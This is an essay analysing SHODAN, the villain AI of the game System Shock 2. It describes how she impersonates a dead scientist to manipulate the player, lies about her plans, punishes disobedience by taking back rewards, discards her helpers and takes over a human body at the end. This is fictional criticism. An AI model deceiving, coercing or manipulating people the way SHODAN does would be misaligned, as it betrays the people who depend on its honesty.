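# SHODAN as a deceptive ally in System Shock 2

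## The ship and the three minds fighting over it

Irrational Games and Looking Glass Studios developed *System Shock 2*, a science-fiction horror game for personal computers, and Electronic Arts published it in August 1999. It is a first-person shooter in which the player also builds up a character's abilities, as in a role-playing game. Jimmy Maher warns in *A Looking Glass Half Empty, Part 2*, a history of Looking Glass, that anyone who plays it purely as a shooter will die repeatedly.

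The game takes place in 2114, mostly aboard the starship Von Braun. The player's character is a soldier who wakes on the ship with no recent memories and with illegal cybernetic implants. Nearly everyone else is dead or infected, so he pieces events together from recorded logs the crew left behind and emails he receives as he explores. SHODAN, the artificial intelligence who was the villain of the first *System Shock* (1994), sends many of the early emails while posing as a surviving scientist, Dr Janice Polito, who is actually dead. What follows reveals the whole plot, including the ending.

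### From Citadel Station to Tau Ceti

The story starts 42 years earlier on Citadel Station, a research and mining station orbiting Saturn. SHODAN (Sentient Hyper-Optimized Data Access Network) runs the station under ethical constraints until a hacker, the player's character in the first game, removes them. She comes to believe that she is a god, kills most of the crew and uses a mutagenic virus to turn the rest into her servants.

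Kieron Gillen, in Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Girl Who Wanted To Be God*, argues that this was a decision rather than a malfunction. In his reading, once the constraints were gone, SHODAN reconsidered her limits and concluded that whoever was god of one station should be god of everything. In the 2023 remake of the first game, the hacker wins by restoring those constraints, and SHODAN becomes docile again, which shows how much the story depends on them. The original designers wanted to offer that choice in 1994 but found it too difficult to build.

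SHODAN's larger plan was to wipe out life on Earth and replace it with life of her own making. She kept some of her experiments in Beta Grove, one of the station's wildlife gardens, and the hacker ejected the grove into space to keep its contents away from Earth. A fragment of SHODAN went with it. According to System Shock Wiki's *The Many*, the grove drifted for thirty years while the organisms inside evolved, then crashed on the planet Tau Ceti V, where they evolved for another twelve years. SHODAN's fragment lay dormant while the organisms became parasitic worms with a single shared mind, which calls itself the Many.

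On Earth, the Citadel scandal bankrupted TriOptimum, the company that had tried to cover it up. Anatoly Korenchkin, a former black-market operator, bought the remains in 2100 and rebuilt the business. In January 2114 it launched the Von Braun, the first ship to travel faster than light, with the inexperienced Korenchkin as captain. The Rickenbacker, a warship commanded by Captain William Diego, had no faster-than-light drive and made the trip attached to the Von Braun.

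Five months into the voyage, the ships picked up a distress signal from Tau Ceti V. In his log, Anatoly Korenchkin dwells on the media rights, patents and land grants that first contact would bring, and admits to "some... coercion" in getting Diego to agree to a joint landing. The landing party found eggs. Bayliss, a member of the party, remembers long blanks, then loading the eggs onto the shuttle while Korenchkin ordered an entire deck of the Von Braun cleared for them. Korenchkin answered "Oh, Captain, WE are not Anatoly" when Diego asked him if he was crazy.

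### XERXES

After Citadel, governments and companies restricted artificial intelligence to rudimentary tasks to prevent a second SHODAN, but a faster-than-light drive required a more capable system. According to System Shock Wiki's *XERXES 8933A/A*, the real Polito secretly developed one years before the voyage. It was more complex than any computer since SHODAN, and two thirds of the development time went into restraining and containing it.

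XERXES was built to obey. In his critical essay *System Shock 2*, Chris Remo (2010) compares it to the perfect soldier, who does his job whatever is happening around him and never judges it. TriOptimum had taken care to avoid true sentience, but Remo points out that a computer with no view of its own about its orders is easier to take over. Polito had also recommended deliberate loopholes that would let the crew bypass XERXES, take temporary control of critical systems and shut it down. These precautions were meant to protect the crew if the computer turned on them. They offered no protection against a crew member who turned on the ship, and may well have helped him.

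The crew had been warned of this. In a log of 4 April, before the ships reached Tau Ceti, Marie Delacroix, the scientist behind the faster-than-light drive, records that someone had made XERXES sing Elvis Presley songs for three hours. The prank was harmless, but it meant that someone without authority had given an order to the machine that runs the ship, and the machine had carried it out. The wiki's article on XERXES attributes the prank to Malick, a hacker in the crew, though a separate fan page, *Malick*, calls him only the likely culprit.

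There is no such doubt about the second break-in. The Many had begun to take over Malick's mind, and it drove him to sabotage the simulation units on the Operations deck that govern XERXES. He finished in about a day and laid traps for anyone who might try to repair them. By the time a security squad shot him, the Many controlled the ship's computer. In what looks like a moment of clarity, he had also hidden the three chips the soldier will need to reverse the damage, giving them to cyborgs he programmed to run from danger.

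XERXES now directs the cameras, gun turrets and robots against anyone who resists infection. Maher notes that players who fail to spot and disable the cameras will be overwhelmed, however fast they shoot. XERXES has no grudge against the soldier and no aim of its own. It still reminds the crew about firearms regulations and Christmas shopping. In one announcement, it apologises for the closure of the shops on deck 5 and then glorifies the flesh in the same tone. It is also still vulnerable to hacking, so a person with enough skill can stand at a turret, hack it and make it shoot at its former allies.

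### The Many

The Many wants to absorb everything alive. It plans to ride the Von Braun to Earth and absorb humanity as it has absorbed the crew. The best witness to how it works is a scientist named Prefontaine. One of its creatures dragged him into its body, a mass of tissue that has grown around both ships. *System Shock 2*, an illustrated playthrough by Psychedelic Eyeball, transcribes the logs he recorded there while waiting for the Many to eat him.

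Prefontaine explains that each egg releases either wasp-like males or a worm-like female. The worm finds a human host, takes over the body and begins to turn it into a human-worm hybrid. The hybrid can then develop into several other forms, and Prefontaine believes that the Many chooses which, depending on the resources each requires, mainly flesh. Spiders are quick to make and need few resources, hulking brutes need more, and the floating creatures with psychic powers need so many that he has seen only one. The Many also eats people, and it feeds corpses into a kind of tube near the place where new eggs emerge.

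Prefontaine first takes the smaller creatures for servants of the large one, then decides that they are all a single organism, with the mass around him as its brain. He wonders whether killing the brain would kill the rest, and the soldier eventually acts on this idea. Prefontaine is frightened, but he also admires the organism, which has captured humanity's greatest ship after only forty years of evolution. He concludes that SHODAN should not play God because she is "far too good at it".

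Unlike XERXES, the Many tries persuasion. It speaks directly into the soldier's mind and begins with an invitation: "What is a drop of rain, compared to the storm?" It tells him that the comrades he thinks dead are alive and singing in its "symphony of life". It cannot understand why he prefers metal to flesh, or why he serves "our mother", SHODAN. Between offers, it threatens to tear him apart. Late in the game, when it is losing, the Many suggests that it judged him too hastily and that, as children of flesh, they could unite against the machine.

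Its converts speak as if the offer were genuine. Miller, midway through his transformation, says, "My head is full of wonderful ideas and experiments". Diego borrows from the Psalms to say that his cup runs over. Korenchkin, who has become a floating psychic monster, is baffled that two survivors want to escape. As he sees it, they are biting the hand that offers them a miracle. He calls SHODAN cold and empty, and his own kind "warm and full".

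Ordinary hybrids give a different account. According to TV Tropes, they apologize as they attack, warn their victims to run, and call out "KILL ME". Both accounts come from people whose minds the Many has invaded, so neither is fully reliable evidence of what joining feels like, but the hybrids' cries deserve more weight. The Many benefits when a convert praises it but not when a hybrid tells its victims to run, which suggests that the cries come from whatever is left of the person. Diego later comes to his senses, and Malick had hidden those chips. Some people in the union that the Many advertises evidently want to get out.

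### SHODAN

Polito found the fragment of SHODAN that had come aboard and woke it. Four decades had passed, but as Gillen observes, for SHODAN it was only yesterday that she had ruled Citadel, and she wants that position back. She also wants to destroy the Many, her own creation, whose disobedience seems to offend her as much as the danger it poses.

SHODAN has very little power of her own. She is inside the ship's computer network, but XERXES controls everything useful in it. She can send messages and award cyber modules, the points with which the player buys new abilities. She also says that, before the game begins, she had a machine knock the soldier unconscious and fit his implants, so she must have been able to use some equipment. Gillen compares her to a chess player who has only pawns left against an opponent with knights, rooks and queens. Remo also finds her brilliant but physically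 powerless, and adds that, unlike XERXES and the Many, who never examine their goals, SHODAN has reasoned her way to hers and can even admit past mistakes.

### Who can reach whom

According to Remo, none of the three minds can directly harm the others. Each has some influence over the ship and the people in it, but they can be hurt "at their core" only through the player.

Most of the plot supports this. The soldier reverses Malick's sabotage and opens XERXES's main data loop to SHODAN. He also kills the brain of the Many, in a place where, the Many tells him, the machine mother cannot help. When SHODAN turns on him at the end, he is the only one left to stop her.

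The three minds get at one another through human beings, not only the soldier, who is the last one available. The Many captured XERXES before the soldier woke up, but it needed Malick to reach the computer's core. SHODAN has also had other helpers, including Polito, who killed herself rather than go on, and Delacroix, whom SHODAN used and then abandoned. Korenchkin complains that the machine mother, SHODAN, has enlisted "avatars", in the plural, against the Many.

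They can also get in each other's way without anyone's help. XERXES cuts off one of the false Polito's emails mid-sentence and apologizes for any inconvenience. This annoys SHODAN but doesn't harm her, so Remo's qualification about the "core" covers it. A more serious problem is that XERXES may not count as a separate side. By the time the soldier wakes, the Many controls XERXES and speaks of protecting it much as one would a loyal servant, so the war he walks into has only two sides, SHODAN and the Many.

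A player could tell the three minds apart by sound alone. Gillen compares XERXES's threats to a station announcement about a late train to Bristol that goes on to mention approaching killer robots and asks listeners to stay where they are. The Many speaks in two male voices and one female voice, which say the same words slightly out of step. SHODAN's voice jumps in pitch and stutters, and she calls people insects. Gillen considers her arguably the most passionate character in the game, and gloriously petty in a way that normally takes a human. But Terri Brosius, who plays her, said that she tried to speak without emotion and varied only her pitch. Her husband Eric Brosius, the sound designer, added the stutters by hand, adding more when a subject irritated SHODAN, so much of her temper came from the editing.

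How each mind speaks is a poor guide to whom the soldier should believe. XERXES is polite and the Many is welcoming, but they are on the side that is absorbing the crew. Yet both tell him the truth about SHODAN. On the medical deck, where he wakes, XERXES asks whether he is allied with "her" and tells him that she once tried to destroy his species. He has little reason to listen, since XERXES has just sent robots to kill him.

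SHODAN needs an uninfected human, and hardly any are left, so she cannot wait for a better ally. Someone has to carry Malick's chips to the simulation units and walk into the body of the Many, where there is no network for her to enter. She cannot use the robots, because XERXES commands them, or the hybrids, because they belong to the Many. A human would probably refuse if he knew who was asking, because SHODAN made the world afraid of thinking machines, so she writes to him as Polito.

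## How SHODAN passes as Dr Polito

Janice Polito was a real member of the crew, and she woke SHODAN. In a log of 25 June 2114, she describes an artefact that seems to be an artificial intelligence speaking English. The artefact was found on an alien planet, but it spoke English because it was SHODAN's fragment from Citadel Station.

Polito soon lost control of the intelligence. *System Shock 2 Marathon Comparison Episode 3* (Lion O Cyborg, 2023), a playthrough that transcribes many of the game's messages, includes a later log in which she urgently warns Delacroix that the intelligence "has integrated itself into the ship's computer". She plays a clip of its voice raging at "insolent children" and adds that someone has ransacked her lab. As she begins to connect the voice with Citadel, the recording breaks off and XERXES asks her to record it again.

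According to Gillen in Rock Paper Shotgun, Polito realised that she had released something dangerous and killed herself rather than be responsible for it. SHODAN says that "Polito was weak".

Dr Polito's death let SHODAN use her name, which was very useful cover. Polito worked in computer operations, so nobody would wonder why she knew about door codes and data links, or why she preferred to send messages rather than meet in person.

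### The implants

SHODAN seems to have used Polito's name before the soldier woke up. On 7 July, a crew member called Grassi recorded a log to Polito about a robot that had arrived with a set of implants and orders in her name. He asked why she wanted someone to have the same augmentations as the Citadel hacker, when these had been illegal since the Citadel disaster. Grassi disliked the orders but apparently believed they came from her.

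Near the end of the game, aboard the Rickenbacker, SHODAN admits that she ordered the operation. She had wanted Polito as her avatar and picked the soldier when Polito failed her. SHODAN is boasting and wants the soldier to see her as his maker, but Grassi's log supports her story.

A player can find that log within minutes of starting. In *System Shock 2 Marathon Comparison Episode 1A*, Lion O Cyborg picks it up near the first machines for spending cyber modules. It is easy to miss because PowerPyx's *system shock 2 remaster collectibles guide* lists 22 audio logs on that deck alone. Even a player who listens closely will probably hear a man complaining that a colleague broke the rules in an emergency, and the log becomes sinister only once the player knows that the colleague was someone else.

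### The first messages

The false Polito's first email reaches the soldier as he steps out of a cryogenic tube. She gives her name and department, tells him he is recovering from surgery and won't remember the last few weeks, and says that some kind of force has hijacked the ship. All of this is true except the name. Then she says, "That's why you volunteered to be implanted with some experimental cybernetic implants."

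Posing as Polito, SHODAN tells the soldier that he volunteered for his implants. He didn't, but he has no memory of what happened and can't contradict her. The lie explains the machinery in his body and hides that someone attacked him to put it there. It also makes him think he has already agreed to fight, so she only has to remind him rather than persuade him.

The player can't contradict her either. The game's opening runs through several years of the soldier's military career but skips the weeks he has lost, so the player wakes up on the Von Braun knowing as little as he does. PC Gamer's *Great moments in PC gaming* describes Polito as an early example of the voice in the player's ear that serves as a tutorial. Players tend to believe such a voice because they usually can't get anywhere in a game without it, and SHODAN can exploit that habit.

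She gives him one goal, to find an elevator and meet her. "Deck 4, can you remember that?" she asks, as if to a patient. She adds that "they're after us both now", which is true of SHODAN, as it would have been of Polito.

Almost at once, wreckage smashes through a window. An emergency shield holds back the vacuum, and SHODAN, posing as Polito, warns the protagonist to get through an airlock before the shield fails. She is right, and he has no time to wonder who she is. Soon afterwards she sends him his first cyber modules and advises him to spend them carefully because they are scarce.

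The rest of the medical deck follows the same pattern. XERXES has shut down the elevator, and she knows that restarting the engine core on deck 1 will bring it back. She also knows that a Dr Watts has the code needed to get down there, that he is probably in the crew section, and that Grassi has a keycard. All these leads are good. When the soldier fits a recharged battery to open a sealed door, she says "Good" and sends more modules. There are also modules lying around the ship, but Lion O Cyborg finds that they never add up to as many as she gives for objectives, so the soldier grows stronger mainly by doing what she tells him.

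### Her temper

On deck 1, she becomes harder to like. *System Shock 2 Marathon Comparison Episode 2* includes the email in which she orders the soldier to move faster and tells him, "Your mind cannot conceive of the stakes we are dealing with." She blames his ignorance on the limits of his mind, whereas a frightened colleague might just tell him he has no idea how bad things are.

In the same email, she gives the soldier the code to a storeroom where she has "laid in some supplies". The code works, and the room contains medicine and a hazard suit. She then says "I must get to deck…" before XERXES cuts her off on behalf of the Many. The listener pictures a woman hurrying through the ship and hiding supplies as she goes, but SHODAN has no body. She may have had a robot fill the storeroom. The interruption also makes Polito seem to be on the soldier's side, because the hijackers appear to want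 to silence her.

Her next message accurately explains how the enemy infects and controls people. She says the creatures are "presumably from the surface of Tau Ceti V", but SHODAN made them, so the uncertainty is feigned. She ends by telling the soldier to understand them and then kill them, which is what she wants. She leaves out that she created them and has her own plans for afterwards.

With the engine core running, the soldier takes the elevator towards deck 4, but it stops at deck 3. "Damn!" says the false Polito, who has just discovered that the Many's growths are blocking the shaft. Her surprise appears genuine, since the delay doesn't help her. To clear the shaft, the soldier has to put a poison called Toxin-A into four environmental regulators. She admits that she can't find out how to use it, and sends him enough modules to learn the research skill and work it out himself.

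An earlier version of this email survives in the game's files. According to The Cutting Room Floor's *System Shock 2*, a wiki article on the game's unused and altered content, the draft told the soldier to look for a special analysing machine and ended with the reminder "Your corpse is useless to me." In the finished game, the gift of modules replaces the machine, which makes her more generous. Lion O Cyborg's version of the finished email stops before the remark about the corpse, but this is only weak evidence that the developers removed the line, because the casual playthrough mixes transcription with jokes. The wiki lists no notable text changes for the medical deck, where she is at her most reassuring.

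The remark about the corpse would have been one of the most honest things she says as Polito. It explains that she gives the soldier good advice only because she needs him alive. She comes close to admitting the same thing in a line that Lion O Cyborg does record from the finished game. When he is slow with the regulators, she asks whether he thinks this is a game and tells him, "It is only through luck and my continued forbearance that you're even alive." This describes their relationship fairly accurately, but it is a bizarre thing for a doctor to say to a fellow survivor.

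By this point, the player has several other reasons to be suspicious. Lion O Cyborg notices that Polito sounds robotic when she says "biotoxin", and nothing like the Polito of the logs. XERXES asks the soldier why he lets "the metal mother" guide him. The real Polito's warning, which contains a scrap of SHODAN's voice, is also on deck 3, so it can expose the impostor shortly before he reaches the meeting.

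### How much of it is a lie

The emails mostly support the reading that SHODAN lies about who she is and what she wants but tells the truth about what to do next. The codes open the doors, the people she names have what she says they have, and the poison kills the growths. She makes mistakes, as with the blocked shaft, but there is no sign that she ever misdirects the soldier on purpose, which would gain her nothing.

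Her reassurances keep him calm and moving, but they are less reliable than her instructions. She tells him "You're safe for the time being" shortly before the window breaks. On deck 3, she says the altered environment shouldn't be dangerous unless he plans to stay for more than a few hours. She may mean only the air, but the deck is also full of worms, poisonous eggs and the armed cyborgs who guard them.

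The claim that he volunteered doesn't fit the simple reading either, because it is a lie about him. SHODAN needs the lie because the truth would give him a grievance against whoever ordered the operation, and at this point he believes Polito is helping him.

The meeting SHODAN arranges as Polito is real in a way, because she needs the protagonist on deck 4, the Operations deck, to undo Malick's sabotage. Polito's body is also there, so SHODAN can't meet him as Polito, and the disguise only has to last until he arrives.

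### The reveal

After spending hours trying to reach Polito, the soldier finds her dead in her office. SHODAN then stops pretending to be her and tells him, "The Polito form is dead, insect. Are you afraid?"

SHODAN speaks of Polito as a form she has used and can now discard. She asks whether the player fears the end of his "trivial existence" and tells him that humanity will "only be a footnote to my magnificence". The footnote will appear in the history of her "origins" in Gillen's transcription, and in the history of her "glory" in TV Tropes' *Nightmare Fuel / System Shock*. In either version, she is thinking about how posterity will see her while she is trapped in a computer network that her enemies control.

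Once the disguise is gone, SHODAN claims credit for everything the player's character has done so far. T0@st, a news editor at the technology site TechPowerUp, quotes her speech in a report on the game's Enhanced Edition. She says her will guided him here and gave him his implants, "the only beauty in that meat you call a body". A few decks earlier he was helping voluntarily, but now she tells him to obey her if he values the meat.

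She doesn't apologise for the deception or justify it. She also doesn't need to explain why he should fight the Many, because he has been doing so since he woke up. The main change is that she can stop being polite, which she had been finding difficult.

### How Irrational made the twist

SHODAN wasn't in the original plan. In Ghost Story Games' *What Might have Been* (2010), Ken Levine, who co-founded Irrational and wrote the game, recalls a story in which the player boarded a spaceship to assassinate a character like Colonel Kurtz in *Apocalypse Now*. Electronic Arts owned the rights to *System Shock* and agreed to publish the game as a sequel. Levine, a devoted fan of the original, felt he couldn't make a sequel without SHODAN, so he rewrote the story.

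That left him with a villain players had already spent a whole game fighting. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Making of*, he asks why the game wouldn't be "Shock 1.5" if she simply said the same things again. So he made her an ally, though a prickly one. He also gave the new hero amnesia, whereas the hacker in the first game was a specific person with a past.

In an earlier draft of the story, the soldier's amnesia concealed more of his past. The Cutting Room Floor reproduces a draft log in which Delacroix passes on a story from SHODAN about a heavily armed undercover agent with cybernetic implants, who had apparently led the expedition to the aliens and given Korenchkin his orders. The picture attached to the log would have shown that this agent was the soldier. In the finished game, he is still a military operative, but the rest of this history is gone. Had it stayed, the player would have faced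 a second betrayal, by the soldier himself, and SHODAN's lie might have mattered less.

Levine wanted to deceive the player as well as the character, and says this was "a new concept in video games". He calls the twist an experiment, which he wanted to pursue once he had the idea, though some of the team resisted it. Jonathan Chey, another founder, doubts that it was there from the start. In PC Invasion's *System Shock 2 roundtable interview with developers Jon Chey and Dorian Hart*, he says that Levine constantly revises his work and probably came up with the twist during development, though only Levine would know.

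The team could reasonably have been reluctant to attempt the reveal. They had little experience of finishing games, and they worked in a single room of about 900 square feet during the eleven-month project. Levine wrote the script for the reveal, and Randy Smith, on loan from Looking Glass, helped to build it in DromEd, the team's level editor. Levine called it a "multimedia presentation" and said it was the most complex sequence in the game to script.

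### Who saw it coming

Although the developers had worked hard to hide SHODAN, they put her face on the box. Chey tells PC Invasion that they did this partly out of desperation. The publisher, Electronic Arts, was supposed to design the cover, but it sent five or six ideas that he remembers as the worst he had ever seen, including one with what looked like a hangman's noose. The team decided to make its own cover. They used SHODAN's head because it was among their best pieces of art, and they had spent a few thousand dollars on it and wanted their money's worth.

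SHODAN was also on the box for a commercial reason. Chey says that she was one of the few things that might attract buyers, and that a picture of a spaceship would have given them even less to go on. The advertising gave away more of the secret than the box did. One American advertisement that Gillen remembers came close to summarising the plot, with the claim that SHODAN didn't need her own body to get what she wanted because "she's got yours".

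Players could learn from the box that SHODAN was in the game, but not where. Anyone who remembered her from 1994 would expect an enemy who announced herself, and could easily spend the first few hours waiting for her to appear. The box made the trick work better for one player, who describes his wait in the comments under *What Might have Been*. He was in a very bad mood by deck 4 because she still hadn't shown up, and he was moved to tears when he entered Polito's room and heard SHODAN's voice.

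Others were less impressed. LittleDwarf, in *System Shock 2 /Let's play/LittleDwarf*, says that the big reveal "wasn't that big for me". Lion O Cyborg points out one clue after another, but had played the game before, which makes them much easier to spot.

The only overall estimate of how many players were fooled comes from Dorian Hart, a Looking Glass developer who worked on the game. He told PC Invasion that "maybe 50-50" of players didn't realise Polito was SHODAN, but he was recalling an impression many years later, and nobody appears to have counted. Players' accounts can't settle the question either, because the people who write about the scene years afterwards are mostly those who loved it.

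Some players had the twist spoiled for them, but Hart thinks most of those who worked it out did so from Polito's attitude. Playing the game again, he was struck by how horrible she is to someone who is running all her errands. Gillen also thinks SHODAN's spiteful asides give her away, and suspects she can't help herself, or doesn't want to.

A player who guesses that Polito is an impostor gains very little, and must follow the same instructions as one who trusts her. The game has no option to confront her or to ignore her and go somewhere else, and the elevator to deck 4 is still the only way forward.

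## Working for SHODAN after the lie is exposed

The soldier leaves Polito's office knowing that SHODAN has been giving him orders, and he continues to follow them. Her first task for him under her own name is to reverse Malick's sabotage of the simulation units.

### Why he keeps obeying

For now, he and SHODAN both want the Many destroyed. "My creation has run rampant," she tells him. "I demand their extermination." The Many is trying to absorb him, so he has his own reasons to agree. She also knows the ship far better than he does, and she still rewards him with cyber modules.

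Kieron Gillen argues in Rock Paper Shotgun that the bargain favours the soldier, because at the start SHODAN needs him much more than he needs her. Remo thinks they depend on each other, since the player has no hope of beating the Many, or even SHODAN herself, without SHODAN's help. Every module she gives him to fight the Many also helps him fight her, so she has to make him strong enough to win her war and hope that she grows faster than he does.

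On the Command deck, the soldier sees two other survivors, Tommy Suarez and Rebecca Siddons, get away in the last working escape pod, which leaves him with no way off the ship. Remo, who had followed the couple through their logs, says that few moments in any game have relieved him as much. Apart from SHODAN, only the Many makes the soldier any offers.

### Taking the ship deck by deck

After the simulation units, SHODAN sends the player to the Recreation deck to switch on a transmitter. The code is scattered among art terminals around the deck, and finding it is tedious. In Pix's Origin Adventures' *System Shock 2 Day 6*, a diary of one playthrough, the player searches the level again for the pictures he missed and finds the last one in an art shop. Along the way he uses an item he is carrying and admits that he has "no idea what this achieves". Alex Wiltshire (2020), in Edge's *System Shock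 2*, describes the player as a puppet. He points out that the first game was essentially lonely, whereas in this one the player constantly receives instructions by email.

Even with the transmitter, SHODAN can't wipe out the infestation, so she opens the lift to the Command deck and asks the soldier to help her gain complete control of the ship. He finds an override card there, takes it back to the command centre on the Operations deck and opens a channel for her to attack XERXES. When the attack fails, SHODAN tells him that they will have to destroy the Von Braun, and that he must first transfer her to the Rickenbacker.

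This was another deception, by her own later account. According to a GameBanshee walkthrough, once the Many is dead she tells the soldier that she never intended to destroy the Von Braun and had wanted its faster-than-light drive all along. She stopped posing as Polito after the reveal, but she kept lying about her plans, and the soldier had no better way to check them than before.

By this stage the Many is losing. McKay, a psychic and one of the last survivors, reports that its cyborgs are loading eggs onto shuttles and that "it looks like they're running scared". SHODAN orders the soldier to blow up the shuttles, and he does.

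### Giving directions and staying frightening

In these hours, much of what SHODAN says is practical, such as which deck to go to or which card to find. Eric Brosius, the sound designer, considered this a problem because a villain who keeps giving directions can easily start to sound like a helpful machine.

Eric and Terri Brosius discussed SHODAN's voice in the Singapore-MIT GAMBIT Game Lab's *Looking Glass Studios Interview Series*. Terri varied her cadence so that SHODAN would sound like a machine imitating human speech and getting it slightly wrong. Eric processed each recording until it sounded like the character, then added the stutters. A single line took him two to four hours.

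Greg LoPiccolo had done the same job on the first game, where the glitches became more frequent as SHODAN's mind deteriorated. He and Eric considered letting the voice evolve for the sequel, but soon decided to keep it close to the original. However, the stutter now followed her mood. This suited a character who mostly gives instructions, because the editing could show that she resented having to give an order even when its words were neutral.

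SHODAN insults the soldier even while he works for her. On the Rickenbacker, he has to reverse the ship's gravity before he can safely pass a sabotaged engine component. The Cutting Room Floor reproduces a draft email in which SHODAN warns him that going near it will destroy the rest of the ship. In the finished game, she berates him for being stupid if he tries to go in too early. Even her praise is insulting: "You are a remarkable example of a pathetic species."

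### Delacroix in the cargo bay

Delacroix, the designer of the ship's drive, is SHODAN's other important helper. In a draft log that The Cutting Room Floor preserves, she tells a friend that the intelligence calling itself SHODAN has a terrible grudge against the worms and "has saved my life more than once". A player who has collected her logs knows she is in much the same position as the soldier, but further along.

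While he is working on the Command deck, she emails him. "I have vital information for you, but I'm trapped in Cargo Bay A," she says, and asks him to come as soon as he can. The meeting is listed among the deck's objectives, but a sealed blast door blocks his way. The door stays shut until he destroys the second of the Many's shuttles on SHODAN's orders, and the explosion wrecks it, which SHODAN did not intend.

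As he approaches it, she says, "Do not presume to go in there, insect," and adds that she will not abide disobedience. Gillen describes stopping on the threshold and wondering what she would or could do. He is reminded of the first game, in which she told the hacker that a room would become his grave and then sent waves of enemies to carry out the threat. Here she has no army to send, and she can't shut the door because it is gone.

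If the soldier goes in, he finds Delacroix dead. Her last log lies beside a corpse, its title garbled but recognisable as "SHODAN's plan". In it, she describes how SHODAN betrayed her, until SHODAN cuts the log off. "I hope you enjoyed your little rebellion, irritant," SHODAN says, and reminds the soldier that "what Shodan gives, she is more than able to take away". She then removes some of his cyber modules. Gillen says she takes the ones he has just found. PowerPyx, in its guide to the 2025 remaster, says the player loses ten modules on leaving the cargo bay.

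Terri Brosius voices both SHODAN and Delacroix, who begs the soldier to come in after SHODAN has ordered him to stay out. The processing on SHODAN's voice and Delacroix's French accent hide the shared actress well.

Ken Levine added the scene because he was frustrated that first-person shooters gave players so little chance to communicate with other characters. SHODAN can talk to the soldier whenever she likes, and he can never speak back, but at the cargo bay the player can answer her by walking through a doorway, and she reacts. The designers of the first game had considered letting SHODAN drain the player's experience points but never built it, and the sequel gave her that power for one scene.

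Until now, SHODAN has rewarded obedience with modules, and the player may have come to think of them as earned. When she takes some back as punishment, she shows that she still considers them hers. Gillen calls the penalty mild, and SHODAN could hardly impose a harsher one, because if she crippled the soldier, she would have nobody to send against the Many. Delacroix had no such protection once SHODAN no longer needed her, and the soldier will lose his when the Many dies.

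A player who obeys keeps the modules but misses the clearest warning in the game. Gillen bets that most players go in, if only to spite SHODAN. The remaster makes the decision easier by awarding a trophy, "Little Rebellion", for going in. Another trophy requires every audio log, including Delacroix's last one, so earning it also means disobeying SHODAN.

### What the truth is worth

Delacroix's log confirms most players' suspicion that SHODAN disposes of her helpers. The soldier leaves the cargo bay with this proof, but his next job is still the one SHODAN has given him.

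Remo thinks this is the best thing about the story. He calls the early reveal a Hitchcockian trick, in which the game gives away its crucial twist and then lets the audience realise that "simply knowing what's going on isn't going to solve anything". The soldier now understands his situation but still has no other ally. Remo finds the frustration of this forced partnership far more compelling than the fight with SHODAN at the end, which takes up a tiny part of the game.

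A good objection to this is that players may not trust SHODAN at all. Gillen says they know from the start that she will betray them and wonder only when. They also can't refuse to work for her without quitting the game, so we can infer very little about their judgement from their cooperation. On this view, the second half of the game tests whether players will do as they are told, and they do because they have paid for the game and want to see the rest of it.

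I think the objection is right about trust, but it does less damage to Remo's argument than it might seem to.

Remo is describing dependence, and a person can depend on someone he doesn't trust. When SHODAN posed as Polito, she tested the player's trust, and many players failed. Once she uses her own name, she asks only for obedience, and the cargo bay is the only place where the game lets the player disobey her and accept a penalty. Even there, he can disobey only on a side matter, by looking at the body of her last helper, and he can't stop working for her.

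### Into the Many

Aboard the Rickenbacker, SHODAN comes closest to offering a real partnership. She boasts that she chose the soldier and had his implants fitted, and tells him that every implant lifts him above his "disgusting flesh". "Perhaps you have potential," she concludes. She seems to mean it as a compliment, though she is mostly admiring her own work.

An escape pod then takes him into the body of the Many, where he no longer has a map and can't return to the earlier decks. Much of his guidance now comes from Prefontaine, the scientist whom the Many ate. In the logs that Psychedelic Eyeball transcribes, Prefontaine traces the nerves running from a blocked passage to a pair of clusters, and correctly guesses that destroying both would open the passage for good. Prefontaine also hid caches of weapons around the creature, although one of its beasts mistook a cache for food and carried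 it off to be chewed.

Few people like the level. PC Gamer's *Ken Levine wanted System Shock 2's final level to be set in outer space* describes it as a giant intestine full of enemies, which can leave a careless player short of supplies for the fight with SHODAN. Levine had wanted the soldier to cross to the Rickenbacker along the outside of the hull, in zero gravity, but his colleagues told him this would take too much work for a single level. He accepted that but still made a level that looked and played differently from the rest of the game, and he now says its weaknesses are "completely on me".

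### SHODAN's new world

After the soldier kills the Many's brain and emerges on the Rickenbacker, SHODAN tells him that she will use the Von Braun's drive to make a new world in her own image, and that he has no place in it.

The drive makes this possible because it moves the ship by altering the space around it to what Delacroix calls "fairly arbitrary specifications". SHODAN has replaced those specifications with her own. Delacroix warns that the effect is small but spreading quickly, and will soon reach Earth. Inside the affected space, SHODAN's memories and rules replace ordinary reality. "You travel within the glory of my memories, insect," she tells the soldier, who walks from the ship's bridge through a corridor of bare geometric shapes into the opening rooms of Citadel Station, which SHODAN has rebuilt from memory.

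Delacroix can warn the soldier about all this because she prepared before she died. According to GameBanshee, she got into SHODAN's data loop and left messages there for him to find if SHODAN ever seized power. She also set up terminals around what she calls the throne room. SHODAN had discarded Delacroix once she was no longer useful, overlooking that she was the person best placed to sabotage her.

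In the final fight, SHODAN appears both as a huge face behind shields and as a humanoid figure that chases the soldier. He can shoot the figure down, but it returns within seconds. The easiest way to win is to hack Delacroix's four terminals, which brings down the shields, and then shoot the face. The soldier therefore beats SHODAN using abilities he gained with her modules and help from Delacroix, whom SHODAN had told him not to visit.

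### The wrong ending

A short video follows. In a comment on Levine's recollections at Ghost Story Games, a reader called Grommell remembers SHODAN's face after the soldier shoots her, and adds "Nah!", apparently his reply to her.

The scene then moves to Tommy and Rebecca's escape pod. Rebecca's logs have made her one of the more likeable people on the ship. In one transcribed by Psychedelic Eyeball, she misses Tommy, plans to wallow in self-pity for an hour before writing to him again, and complains that she had to travel 67 trillion miles to meet a man. When she wakes up laughing in the pod, she is SHODAN, who spent the game persuading humans to act for her and now has a human body of her own. Tommy is in the same position as the soldier at the beginning, alone with SHODAN and believing she is somebody else.

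Levine had scripted a different ending, an elaborate sequence in which SHODAN would try to kill the soldier in a last double-cross, with a "cyber stinger" in view to build tension. An outside team made the video, and because of miscommunication or a difference of ideas, Levine recognised nothing in it from his script. The developers had no time to make another, so they could only edit what they had and write new lines to fit it, which Levine compares to making soup from a bag of salt and a couple of pinto beans. He says the result "wasn't the right ending for the game".

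Remo calls the scene silly. It effectively cancels Tommy and Rebecca's escape, though he says this doesn't spoil the relief he felt when they got away. Several readers who commented on Levine's account liked the ending more than he did. Grommell found it satisfying and called Rebecca's laugh "a great final spook", and serrin had always thought the ending was great, mainly because it hinted so strongly at a sequel.

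## What critics and later games made of SHODAN

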